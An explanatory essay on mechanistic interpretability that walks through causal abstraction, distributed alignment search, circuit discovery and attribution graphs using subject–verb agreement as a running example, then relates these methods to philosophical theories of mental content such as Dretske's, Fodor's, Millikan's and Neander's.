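The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the output for two pairs that both differ would be 1.98, which is wrong. The weights also have to be slightly above −1, because at exactly −1 the output would always be 0, which means "same".

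To align the two, we match each input Aᵢ with xᵢ. B₁ corresponds to the units h₁ and h₂ together, and the map τ gives it the value 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C to y. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. Here is one interchange:

1. Run both on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1). The network's first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and y is 0.01, so it answers "different". The algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so it also answers "different".
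2. Run both on a source input that begins (0, 1). The units h₁ and h₂ are now (0, 1), and B₁ is 0.
3. Run the base input again with h₁ and h₂ from the source. The first hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), the last sum is −1.98, and the network answers "same". The algorithm, with B₁ set to 0, has two equal variables and also answers "same".

Every other interchange also falls under one of the four rows, so the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of this network, but only for values that the network produces. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 0.001 and 0 in the base run. They are unequal, so B₁ should be 0 and the answer should be "same". But the last sum is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so the network answers "different". *Causal Abstraction* avoids such cases by defining the map only for hidden values that some input produces.

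Larger networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of interchanges on which the two agree. For a variable X and a set D of pairs of base input b and source input c, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ [network's output on b with the candidate state from c = algorithm's output on b with X from c],

where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. IIA depends heavily on the pairs. If we draw inputs at random for the sameness task, B₁ has the same value in the base and the source half of the time, and the output then shouldn't change. Swapping a state that has no effect at all would therefore score 50%.

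### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each pair in its own units, but training usually spreads information over many units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide a variable. Their example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

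and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Suppose the algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, and we match these with h₁ and h₂. On the base input (0, 1), the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94). If we import the first variable from the source (1, 1), the algorithm's answer becomes "true". But importing h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), a sum of 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

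The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden units back makes the first coordinate exactly x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer is "true". So the network did have a separate variable for x₁, although neither hidden unit corresponded to it.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. To look for the variable N in a language model, a researcher would proceed as follows:

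1. Choose a layer and a token position, and a number k of dimensions for N.
2. Start with a random rotation matrix R. For a base and a source sentence, compute the rotated activations z = Rh.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's z with those of the source, multiply by R⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations, and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the model's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap of N, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
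5. After many such pairs, measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

With k = 1, step 3 is the patch along a single direction v from the previous section. A probe selects v by how well it separates the labels, whereas DAS selects it by whether swaps along it have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, which allows any invertible function in place of the rotation and reserves a subspace for activity that doesn't matter to the task.

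### The first results

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality, with a random vector for each object. It solved the task perfectly, even for objects that it had never seen. They then compared three algorithms, all of which also solve the task: one computes the relation within each pair, one computes only the first pair's relation, and one only stores the identity of the first object until the last step. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between them. The best IIA in the first hidden layer was:

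| What the algorithm stores | Learned rotation | Search over groups of units | Units closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object's identity | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A rotation matched the two relations perfectly, but no group of individual units came close. The search over groups covered only neighbouring units, which may be why it did worse than the units closest to the rotation. The object's identity scored about as well as a swap with no effect. The researchers also trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first relation, to test whether that subspace held a copy of the first object. This rotation scored 0.51, so the network seems to have computed sameness rather than just storing the objects.

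These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they show how well a rotation can fit those pairs, not how well it generalises. The first two rows show that a high IIA doesn't always identify a single algorithm. An algorithm that stores only the first relation is a coarser description of one that stores both relations, so the network can match both algorithms at once.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also used the second rotation on a version of BERT that had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation could recover the first word's identity from this subspace almost as well, at 0.97 to 0.98. They conclude that the state stored the identities of the two words, not the relation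 between them as such.

The same mistake could occur with grammatical number. A state at "man" that encodes the whole word would pass the swap test for N, because replacing it with the state at "girls" also changes the verb to "wave". To rule this out, a researcher has to check that the swap changes nothing else about the subject. If the swap imports only the number of "girls", the model should write "wave" but still treat the subject as male.

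### How DAS compares with other methods

One task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes this kind of check. The task asks for a city's country, continent or language. When researchers swap the state for "continent", the answer should change if the question is about the continent and stay the same if it is about the country or language. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and half ask about another one.

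The other tasks also rely on pairs for which different variables predict different outputs. In multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, with the letter D, and second in the source question, with the letter R. Importing the position should give B, the second letter in the base question, while importing the letter should give R. In addition problems, the variable is whether to carry a one. Importing it from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

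Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the whole activation and with three methods that learn which entries of a fixed list to swap. The list was the ordinary coordinates, the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a public SAE. The scores below are IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns come from school science questions.

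| What is swapped | Answer's position | Answer's letter | Carried one | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Ordinary coordinates | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| SAE features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
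| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only method that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. They treat its score as a target for methods that learn features without labels. SAE features did no better overall than ordinary coordinates, and often did worse. These results agree with the artificial-grammar experiments, in which supervised methods were also better for known concepts.

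The lead is smaller at the best layer, the one researchers would normally choose. Swapping the whole activation at that layer works every time for the answer's letter, so a perfect score there isn't evidence for a particular subspace. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B, selecting ordinary coordinates beat DAS at the best layer for this variable, 99% to 94%. The researchers didn't tune any of the methods exhaustively.

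None of the methods convincingly found the carried one. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma scores as chance and the Llama scores as faint signs of success. The models may not add by carrying a one, or they may encode the variable in a way that no linear subspace captures. The researcher may also have looked in the wrong place. A low IIA doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The benchmark includes only examples that the model answers correctly, so a good score doesn't explain the model's mistakes. A similar test for grammatical number would leave out every sentence in which the model writes "wave" instead of "waves" after "The man with the children".

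In an open competition based on the benchmark, some teams did better by replacing the rotation with more flexible functions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions or small neural networks in training. A more flexible function can raise the score even if the model doesn't encode the variable nonlinearly, so these improvements don't by themselves show that it does.

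### What the researcher has to supply

DAS can only test an algorithm that someone has thought of. Thinking of one is easy for subject–verb agreement, but nobody can write down an algorithm for everything a language model does when it predicts the next word. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call the step of proposing candidate algorithms highly ad hoc and add that a successful alignment doesn't guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise treat abstraction as necessary for implementing a computation but don't claim that it is sufficient.

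Sun and Toneva try to avoid the first step by testing whether two models use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They make many variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, so the variants keep the same algorithm. They then test whether activations are more similar among variants of one model than between variants of different models. On 600 small transformers built to implement six known algorithms, their measure separated those that sort a list from those that count its entries. This could let researchers apply an explanation of a small model to a larger one, but they would still have to explain the small model first.

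The researcher must also choose the layer, the position and the size of the subspace. In the sameness network with 16 hidden units, one dimension per relation gave an IIA of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. More dimensions make a match easier, and at the extreme the swap replaces the whole activation. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each size and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns the size along with the rotation, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to swap. Both methods involve a large search for a subspace that affects the output, and such a search can also find one of the misleading subspaces that Makelov and colleagues describe.

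The most consequential choice is which functions to allow in the alignment map. DAS normally allows only rotations, and so assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite exceptions in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

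Allowing more functions can produce variables that the network never computes separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the sameness task with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but D₂ is already the final answer, which the output copies. No part of the circuit stores B₂, whether the second pair matches, but we can calculate it because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Take the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), where D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. To import B₂ = 1 from another input, we set D₂ to 1 so that it equals D₁, and the circuit answers "same", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so B₂ gets an IIA of 100%. No rotation can do this, because "D₁ and D₂ are equal" isn't a linear function of the two.

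Researchers could disagree about whether this circuit really represents the second pair's relation. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted, which makes the test useless. The paper also repeats the original experiment on hierarchical equality with more powerful maps. Rotations had matched both relations in the first hidden layer but reached at most 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third, which suggested that the separate relations were available only early in the network. With the more powerful maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

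Researchers can check how much of a match comes from the map itself by fitting the map to an untrained network. Control tasks provide a similar check for probes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this by searching for rotations in random networks that performed at chance. The search couldn't raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

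## Choosing a circuit

Researchers who use distributed alignment search start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. Circuit researchers usually first find the parts of the network that carry out a behaviour and then try to work out what each part does, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "where-then-what". They look for a correlate that is a process with connected stages. For example, they might call the middle stage of a chain "plural" partly because the chain starts at "men" and ends by making "wave" more likely.

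### How circuit discovery works

Researchers first describe the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges link each component to the later ones that receive its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search for a circuit as a series of estimates. For subject–verb agreement, it would go as follows:

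1. Collect pairs of clean and corrupted sentences, such as "The man with the children" and "The men with the children", and choose a metric, such as the verb score.
2. Run the clean sentence, but replace what passes along one edge with its value from the corrupted sentence. The edge's score is the change in the metric.
3. Average each edge's score over all the pairs.
4. Keep the edges whose average scores are above a threshold.
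5. Ablate everything outside this circuit and check whether the model still chooses the same verbs.

Computing exact scores takes two runs per edge and sentence pair, so GPT-2 small would need about 65 million runs for 1,000 pairs. Most researchers therefore estimate each score by multiplying the metric's gradient by the change in the edge's value. If the verb score rises by 0.4 per unit of the edge's value and the patch would lower that value by 2, the estimated effect is −0.8.

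The gradient estimate is only reliable for small changes. When Solinsky and Pakhomov used gradients to look for plural features on nouns inside a relative clause, they found only one of the three features they had found in other sentences. Full patching showed that the other two also had strong effects there. Researchers often improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

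### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually judge the resulting circuit by three criteria, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines formally. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without a set K of its components. F(C) is the value of the metric when only C is working.

- C is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is *complete* if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K. Damaging the circuit and damaging the model in the same way then have similar results.
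- C is *minimal* if every component makes a large difference in at least one situation, possibly only after the removal of some others.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of why faithfulness isn't enough. The example has the same structure as the earlier network, where either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce "waves". Here each head carries a 1 for singular subjects and a 0 for plural ones, and ablating a head sets it to 0.

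| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | no | yes |
| B alone | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

A circuit with only head A always gives the right verb. But if we remove A, this circuit can't produce "waves", whereas the full model still produces it through head B. The circuit with both heads is minimal because removing A makes a difference once B is gone.

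A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit has no reason to choose A over B. Intervening on single heads distinguishes the possible circuits. If the subject is plural and we set B to 1, the model writes "waves", but the circuit with only A predicts "wave". Only the circuit with both heads correctly predicts the model's output for every such intervention.

Checking completeness is much harder in a real model. Even a circuit of 18 neurons and one head, which Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b, has 524,288 subsets to remove. Sun and Toneva don't require minimality, because finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the three criteria trade off against each other and that some tasks may have no circuit that meets them all.

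### How the settings change the circuit

Which edges a researcher keeps depends partly on the type of ablation. For example, zero ablation on sentences with singular subjects can miss an edge that is active only for plural subjects. It also depends on the threshold, because many edges may score close to it. If the threshold is 0.20 and two edges score 0.21 and 0.19, a slightly different sample of sentences could reverse which one the researcher keeps.

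Méloux and colleagues measured this instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three tasks that included subject–verb agreement. They resampled the sentence pairs 100 times and varied the corruption and how they estimated and averaged scores. They had enough compute to calculate exact scores only for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and even these scores varied widely between inputs. Gradient estimates added further error, and every search method returned very different circuits under nearly every kind of variation. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

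Mahale tested the same model on the same task but varied seven choices at once, using only options from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differed in size: a third had 10 edges and others had 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one, the two share only 1% of their combined edges.

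It is more informative to ask whether two analysts would describe the model differently. Mahale translated each circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. The table gives the share of pairs with different claims when analysts agree in advance on one setting:

| Setting that analysts agree on | Pairs with different claims |
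|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Evaluation metric | 59% |
| Type of ablation | 70% |
| Threshold | 71% |
| Sample of prompts | 73% |

The most common claim was that the behaviour is in early layers, and the second most common was that it is in late ones. The type of ablation and corruption mostly affected the circuit's size, while the metric most affected the claim. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still led to different claims about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the searches do find something about the model, but an analyst's settings also affect where she locates the behaviour. The preprint covers one model and one task, and over half of its circuits come from a single metric because the threshold rule discarded so many circuits from the other metrics.

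Different circuits might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs for a fixed task led to circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale's circuits weren't interchangeable, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect. The two results may be compatible, since Mahale also varied the search method.

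There is a mathematical reason to expect several faithful circuits. GPT-2 small has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of 200 edges, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that sets with little overlap can make nearly the same total contribution to the output. If the model prefers "waves" by a clear margin, a small difference in that total doesn't change the verb. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small, chosen groups of neurons in language models from three families. It found that alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer, although the argument about margins might suggest the opposite.

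### Attribution graphs

Even a stable circuit of heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret, because each component may take part in many behaviours. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built circuits from learned features. They used a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*.

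To explain the model's response to one prompt, researchers keep the attention patterns from the original run and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The replacement model then produces exactly the original output on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is now the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "plural noun" feature is active at 2 and its connection to a "say a plural verb" feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions from the input words through the active features to the next word.

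The researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges, read the passages that activate the remaining features, and name them. They also manually group features with similar roles. For example, they might combine a feature for plural people with one for plural animals into a group called "plural subject". The graph's main stages therefore depend on the researchers' judgement as well as the calculated weights. To test these stages, the researchers intervene on the same features in the original model.

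The replacement model reproduces only part of the original model's behaviour. Without the error terms, it predicted the same next word as the original in about half of cases. In a companion paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also keeps the attention patterns fixed. A graph can therefore show that number information moved from "men" to the verb's position without showing why the head attended to "men" instead of a nearer noun, which is much of what we would want to explain about subject–verb agreement.

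### A circuit for grammatical number

Solinsky and Pakhomov built on Anthropic's work to trace grammatical number through Pythia-70m, a model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention and MLP components, then narrowed down the features in several steps:

1. They compared each feature's activity in paired sentences that differed only in the subject's number, and kept it if the two sets of values hardly overlapped. Their measure is the probability that a random plural value is higher than a random singular one, minus the probability that it is lower. It had to be above 0.7 or below −0.7.
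2. They used gradients to select the features most likely to affect the verb.
3. They patched each remaining feature with its value from the paired sentence, and kept it if this moved the model's verb preference more than 20% of the way to its value in that sentence.
4. They applied the same 20% rule to the effect of one feature on a later one.
5. If a direct effect mostly disappeared when they held the features in between at their normal values, they removed the direct link from the circuit.

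The fourth step uses the normalised effect from patching. When researchers changed a plural feature at "dogs" to its value at "dog", a later feature that promotes plural verbs moved on average 75% of the way to its singular value. They measured verb preference over 367 pairs of verb forms, because a feature that affects only "is" and "are" might have more to do with tense than with number.

The first step excludes features that affect the verb but normally carry different information. Activating one feature at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. In ordinary runs, however, its activity tracked whether "dog" was singular or plural, although the next verb has to agree with "man".

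In the final circuits, plural nouns produced plural verbs mainly by suppressing a feature that selects singular verbs by default. Number information reached the verb's position both directly and through the word after the subject. The second route helps to explain a mistake the model makes with phrases like "The lawyers that the minister". The next verb should agree with "minister", but the model copies a plural feature from "lawyers" onto every word of the clause. Removing this feature from "minister" made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

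Solinsky and Pakhomov use a behaviourist account of what a feature means. They treat the prompt as a stimulus and the model's words as the response, and hold that features get their meaning from the causal chains between the two. A feature means something like "plural person" because nouns such as "women" and "voters" activate it and because it makes plural verbs more likely. Because the model has no body or senses, they deny that its words refer to things in the world.

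On this account, two features with the same causes and effects would mean the same thing. The researchers found bundles of features that behaved almost identically, and suspect that their SAEs had split single features. Whether a link is in the circuit also depends on the 20% rule, so a slightly different cut-off would change some of the causal chains that include a feature.

The researchers couldn't explain how an attention head finds the subject. They studied the query vector of one important head, which determines where the head attends. Removing a single SAE feature from this vector cut the transfer of number information by more than half for 11.0% of the features. Removing a random direction did so in 11.6% of cases, so the SAE had not isolated anything useful there. Their gradient screening also missed important features in the two larger models.

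### Every explanation of a small network

A language model has too many candidate circuits for anyone to list them all, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux, Maniu and others, uses networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

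They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1", whose values were consistent with the neuron's activity. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might implement them. Both algorithms matched the network with an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 ways of matching them.

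Other tasks and sizes gave similar results. The researchers trained networks on four logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, even though they counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

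Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In a second XOR network, one of the 12 sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations. The researchers also ask why we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly, although the totals count them separately. Two of the 24 interpretations disagree only about one neuron. In both interpretations, the neuron's first input means "not both" and its second means "neither", but the neuron computes "first or second" in one and just "first" in the other. These give different answers only if the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens when the network runs normally because "neither" implies "not both". Similarly, of the four algorithms that match this network, one assigns "both" to a neuron and another assigns "not both" to the same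 neuron, which amounts to swapping the names of 0 and 1.

Other differences are substantial. In the same network, either of two neurons can stand for "at least one", as with the redundant heads A and B, so an experimenter who wanted to remove that information would need to know about both.

### Accepting several explanations or adding conditions

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. It also notes that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that its results let us predict and control a model. This reply works as long as the explanations agree about every intervention we care about. It doesn't help someone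 who wants to erase grammatical number from the two-head model, because if she finds the circuit with only A, she will wrongly expect ablating A to be enough.

The alternative is to set a stricter standard for explanations. The same paper suggests taking causal abstraction more seriously, so that an explanation accounts for every state of the network and gives a causal reason for leaving out any component. In the two-head example, this would rule out the circuits with only one head. Testing unusual combinations of values could also decide between "first or second" and "first", but this would put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Researchers may disagree about whether its response in that state is part of how it computes XOR.

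Training a network on more tasks also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. The researchers had expected this, since a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity for redundant pathways. Language models perform far more tasks, but they are also far larger, and larger networks had many more explanations in these experiments.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by the standards philosophers of science apply to theories. They give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change to the explanation improves its balance of accuracy and complexity. They favour *compact proofs*, a method in which researchers turn an explanation into a formal proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound on accuracy or a shorter proof. Nobody yet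 knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses instability by guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. This would make a researcher's number circuit less likely to depend on a few unusual sentences, but it wouldn't rule out a second circuit that is equally stable and faithful.

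## Whether the choice needs a causal theory

A researcher who calls a feature "plural" might mean that plural subjects activate it, that it makes the model write plural verbs such as "wave", or that later layers use it as a record of the subject's grammatical number. The procedures for finding directions, SAE features and circuits don't determine which meaning is intended, and different internal states can fit different meanings. People who think the label needs a causal theory may mean either of two theories.

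A *causal theory of content* explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another in terms of what causes the state, what the state causes, or both. With such a theory, we could decide whether a feature is about plural subjects or about any nearby plural noun.

A *causal theory of explanation* is an account of what makes a state part of the reason for some behaviour. The best-known one comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X explains Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other relevant factors stay fixed. A state that meets this condition is a *difference-maker*. If we know the difference-makers, we can work out what would have happened if they had been different, such as which verb the model would have written with a particular feature switched off.

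A researcher can hold either theory without the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to theories of content based on structural correspondence. On these theories, a state represents something because its parts are related in the same way as the things it stands for, like the points on a map. Someone who accepts that can still accept Woodward's account of explanation. Someone could also hold that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, while thinking that explaining behaviour means finding general laws rather than the factors that make a difference to it.

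### The disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory bases a state's content on the information it carries. A state carries the information that something is a horse only if the probability of a horse, given the state and the background conditions, is 1. Suppose horses cause a certain internal state in an animal, and cows on dark nights cause it too. When the state occurs, the probability of a horse is below 1, but the probability of "a horse, or a cow on a dark night" is 1. If the state is about whatever it carries information about, this disjunction is its content, and an animal that responds to a cow on a dark night isn't making a mistake. It could never make one, because anything that caused the state would become part of the content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

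Language models raise the same problem. In "The lawyers that the minister", the plural feature that Pythia-70m copies from "lawyers" is also active at "minister". We would like to call this an error about the number of "minister", but the feature is correct if we take it to stand for "this noun or an earlier one is plural".

Dretske answered that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only horses cause it. Jerry Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have caused the state during that period, so the state only ever carried the information "horse or cow on a dark night". The objection is even stronger for language models, since nobody keeps misleading sentences out of their training text.

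Fodor's own answer is *asymmetric dependence*. Cows cause the state only because they can look like horses. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped, perhaps because the nights became brighter. The state is about horses because its connection with cows depends on its connection with horses, and not the other way round.

Fodor's condition may not help with a network. Suppose a single attention head copies plural marking from any noun before the verb. Disabling the head breaks both the connection with subjects and the connection with nearby nouns, because both depend on the head. Neither connection depends on the other, so the condition doesn't favour "the subject is plural" over the alternatives.

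Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead explain what a state represents by its function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because evolution selected hearts for pumping it. On a *teleological* theory of content, a state can likewise have the function of indicating horses even if a cow sets it off one night, so responding to the cow is an error.

On Millikan's theory, a state represents whatever has to be true for the mechanism that uses it, the *consumer*, to do its job in the normal way. On Neander's theory, it represents whatever the mechanism that produces it, the *producer*, has the function of responding to. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors because it got them food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's state is about food. The frog's visual system has the function of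 responding to small, dark, moving things, so on Neander's theory the state is about those. If an experimenter throws a small, dark pellet and the frog snaps at it, the state is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's.

On Nicholas Shea's account, as Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it correlates with the property and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If an animal's internal state correlates both with horses and with cows on dark nights, only the correlation with horses explains why the animal's behaviour towards horses succeeds.

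Training seems an obvious source of functions for a language model, because gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss. But Harding notes that models go through pre-training and then tuning, which have different objectives, and that it's unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count. People also select among whole models, soon abandoning the less successful ones.

A further difficulty is that pre-training rewards predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Writers sometimes make a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of the subject. A state that slightly raises the probability of "wave" after "The man with the children" could therefore be doing what training favoured. Whether it is in error depends on whether we take its task to be grammatical agreement or text prediction.

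### One pair of features, two choices

These theories can lead to different choices between the same two candidates. Suppose a model has a "noun feature" at the subject and a "verb feature" at the position where it predicts the verb. Singular and plural subjects are equally common, and nearly all of the verb feature's activity on singular subjects comes from nearby plural nouns such as "children".

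| | Noun feature | Verb feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active when the subject is plural | 98% | 80% |
| Active when the subject is singular | 2% | 20% |
| Information about the subject's number | 0.86 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Result of switching it off when active | no change | "wave" becomes "waves" |

If content depends on what a state carries information about, the noun feature is the better candidate. When it is active, the subject is plural 98% of the time, compared with 80% for the verb feature. (Dretske's strict condition would exclude both, because neither figure is 100%.)

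On Millikan's theory, the verb feature is the better candidate because it has a consumer, namely the later layers that select the verb form. Selecting "wave" is correct when the subject is plural, so the feature's content is "the subject is plural", and the feature is false when it is active on "The man with the children". The noun feature has no consumer and therefore no content. The verb feature is also the better candidate on Shea's account, because only its correlation with the subject's number helps explain the model's correct verbs.

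Neander's theory is harder to apply. Under it, a state represents what a mechanism has the function of responding to. A feature that never affected the output can't have lowered the loss, so training would have given it no function. The noun feature would then represent nothing, unless the model used it earlier in training. That is possible, since the heads that carry number in Pythia-1b changed during training.

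A researcher would choose the noun feature if she used a probe and the verb feature if she used ablation, much as with the input and output features of SAEs. If she uses only one of these methods, she is taking a position on what "represents plural" means, even if she has never considered a theory of content.

### Harding's tests and the probes they need

Harding intends her three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) to suit producer theories, consumer theories and several others. She turns each criterion into a test based on probes.

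A state passes the information test if researchers can train a successful probe on it. To test use, they need an intervention a on the activation h that meets her two conditions for a proper ablation. Let g be any successful number probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read h. The *ablate condition* is

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every such g,

where H is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.6 after it, H rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the intervention meets the condition for that probe. The *control condition* concerns every other property Y:

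KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where KL measures how far the prediction of a probe for Y has moved. The model uses the information on a given input if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding replaces the ablation with a *correct* intervention, which moves the predictions of all the plausible probes towards the true label and again leaves other properties alone. If this improves the output, the state misrepresents the property. In her example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the probes' predictions for that word towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

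An ordinary patch is a poor substitute here. Replacing the state at "waltzes" with one from another sentence shows what BERT would do with that other state. This corrects the mistake only if BERT represented the word in the other sentence correctly, which the researcher would have to establish separately.

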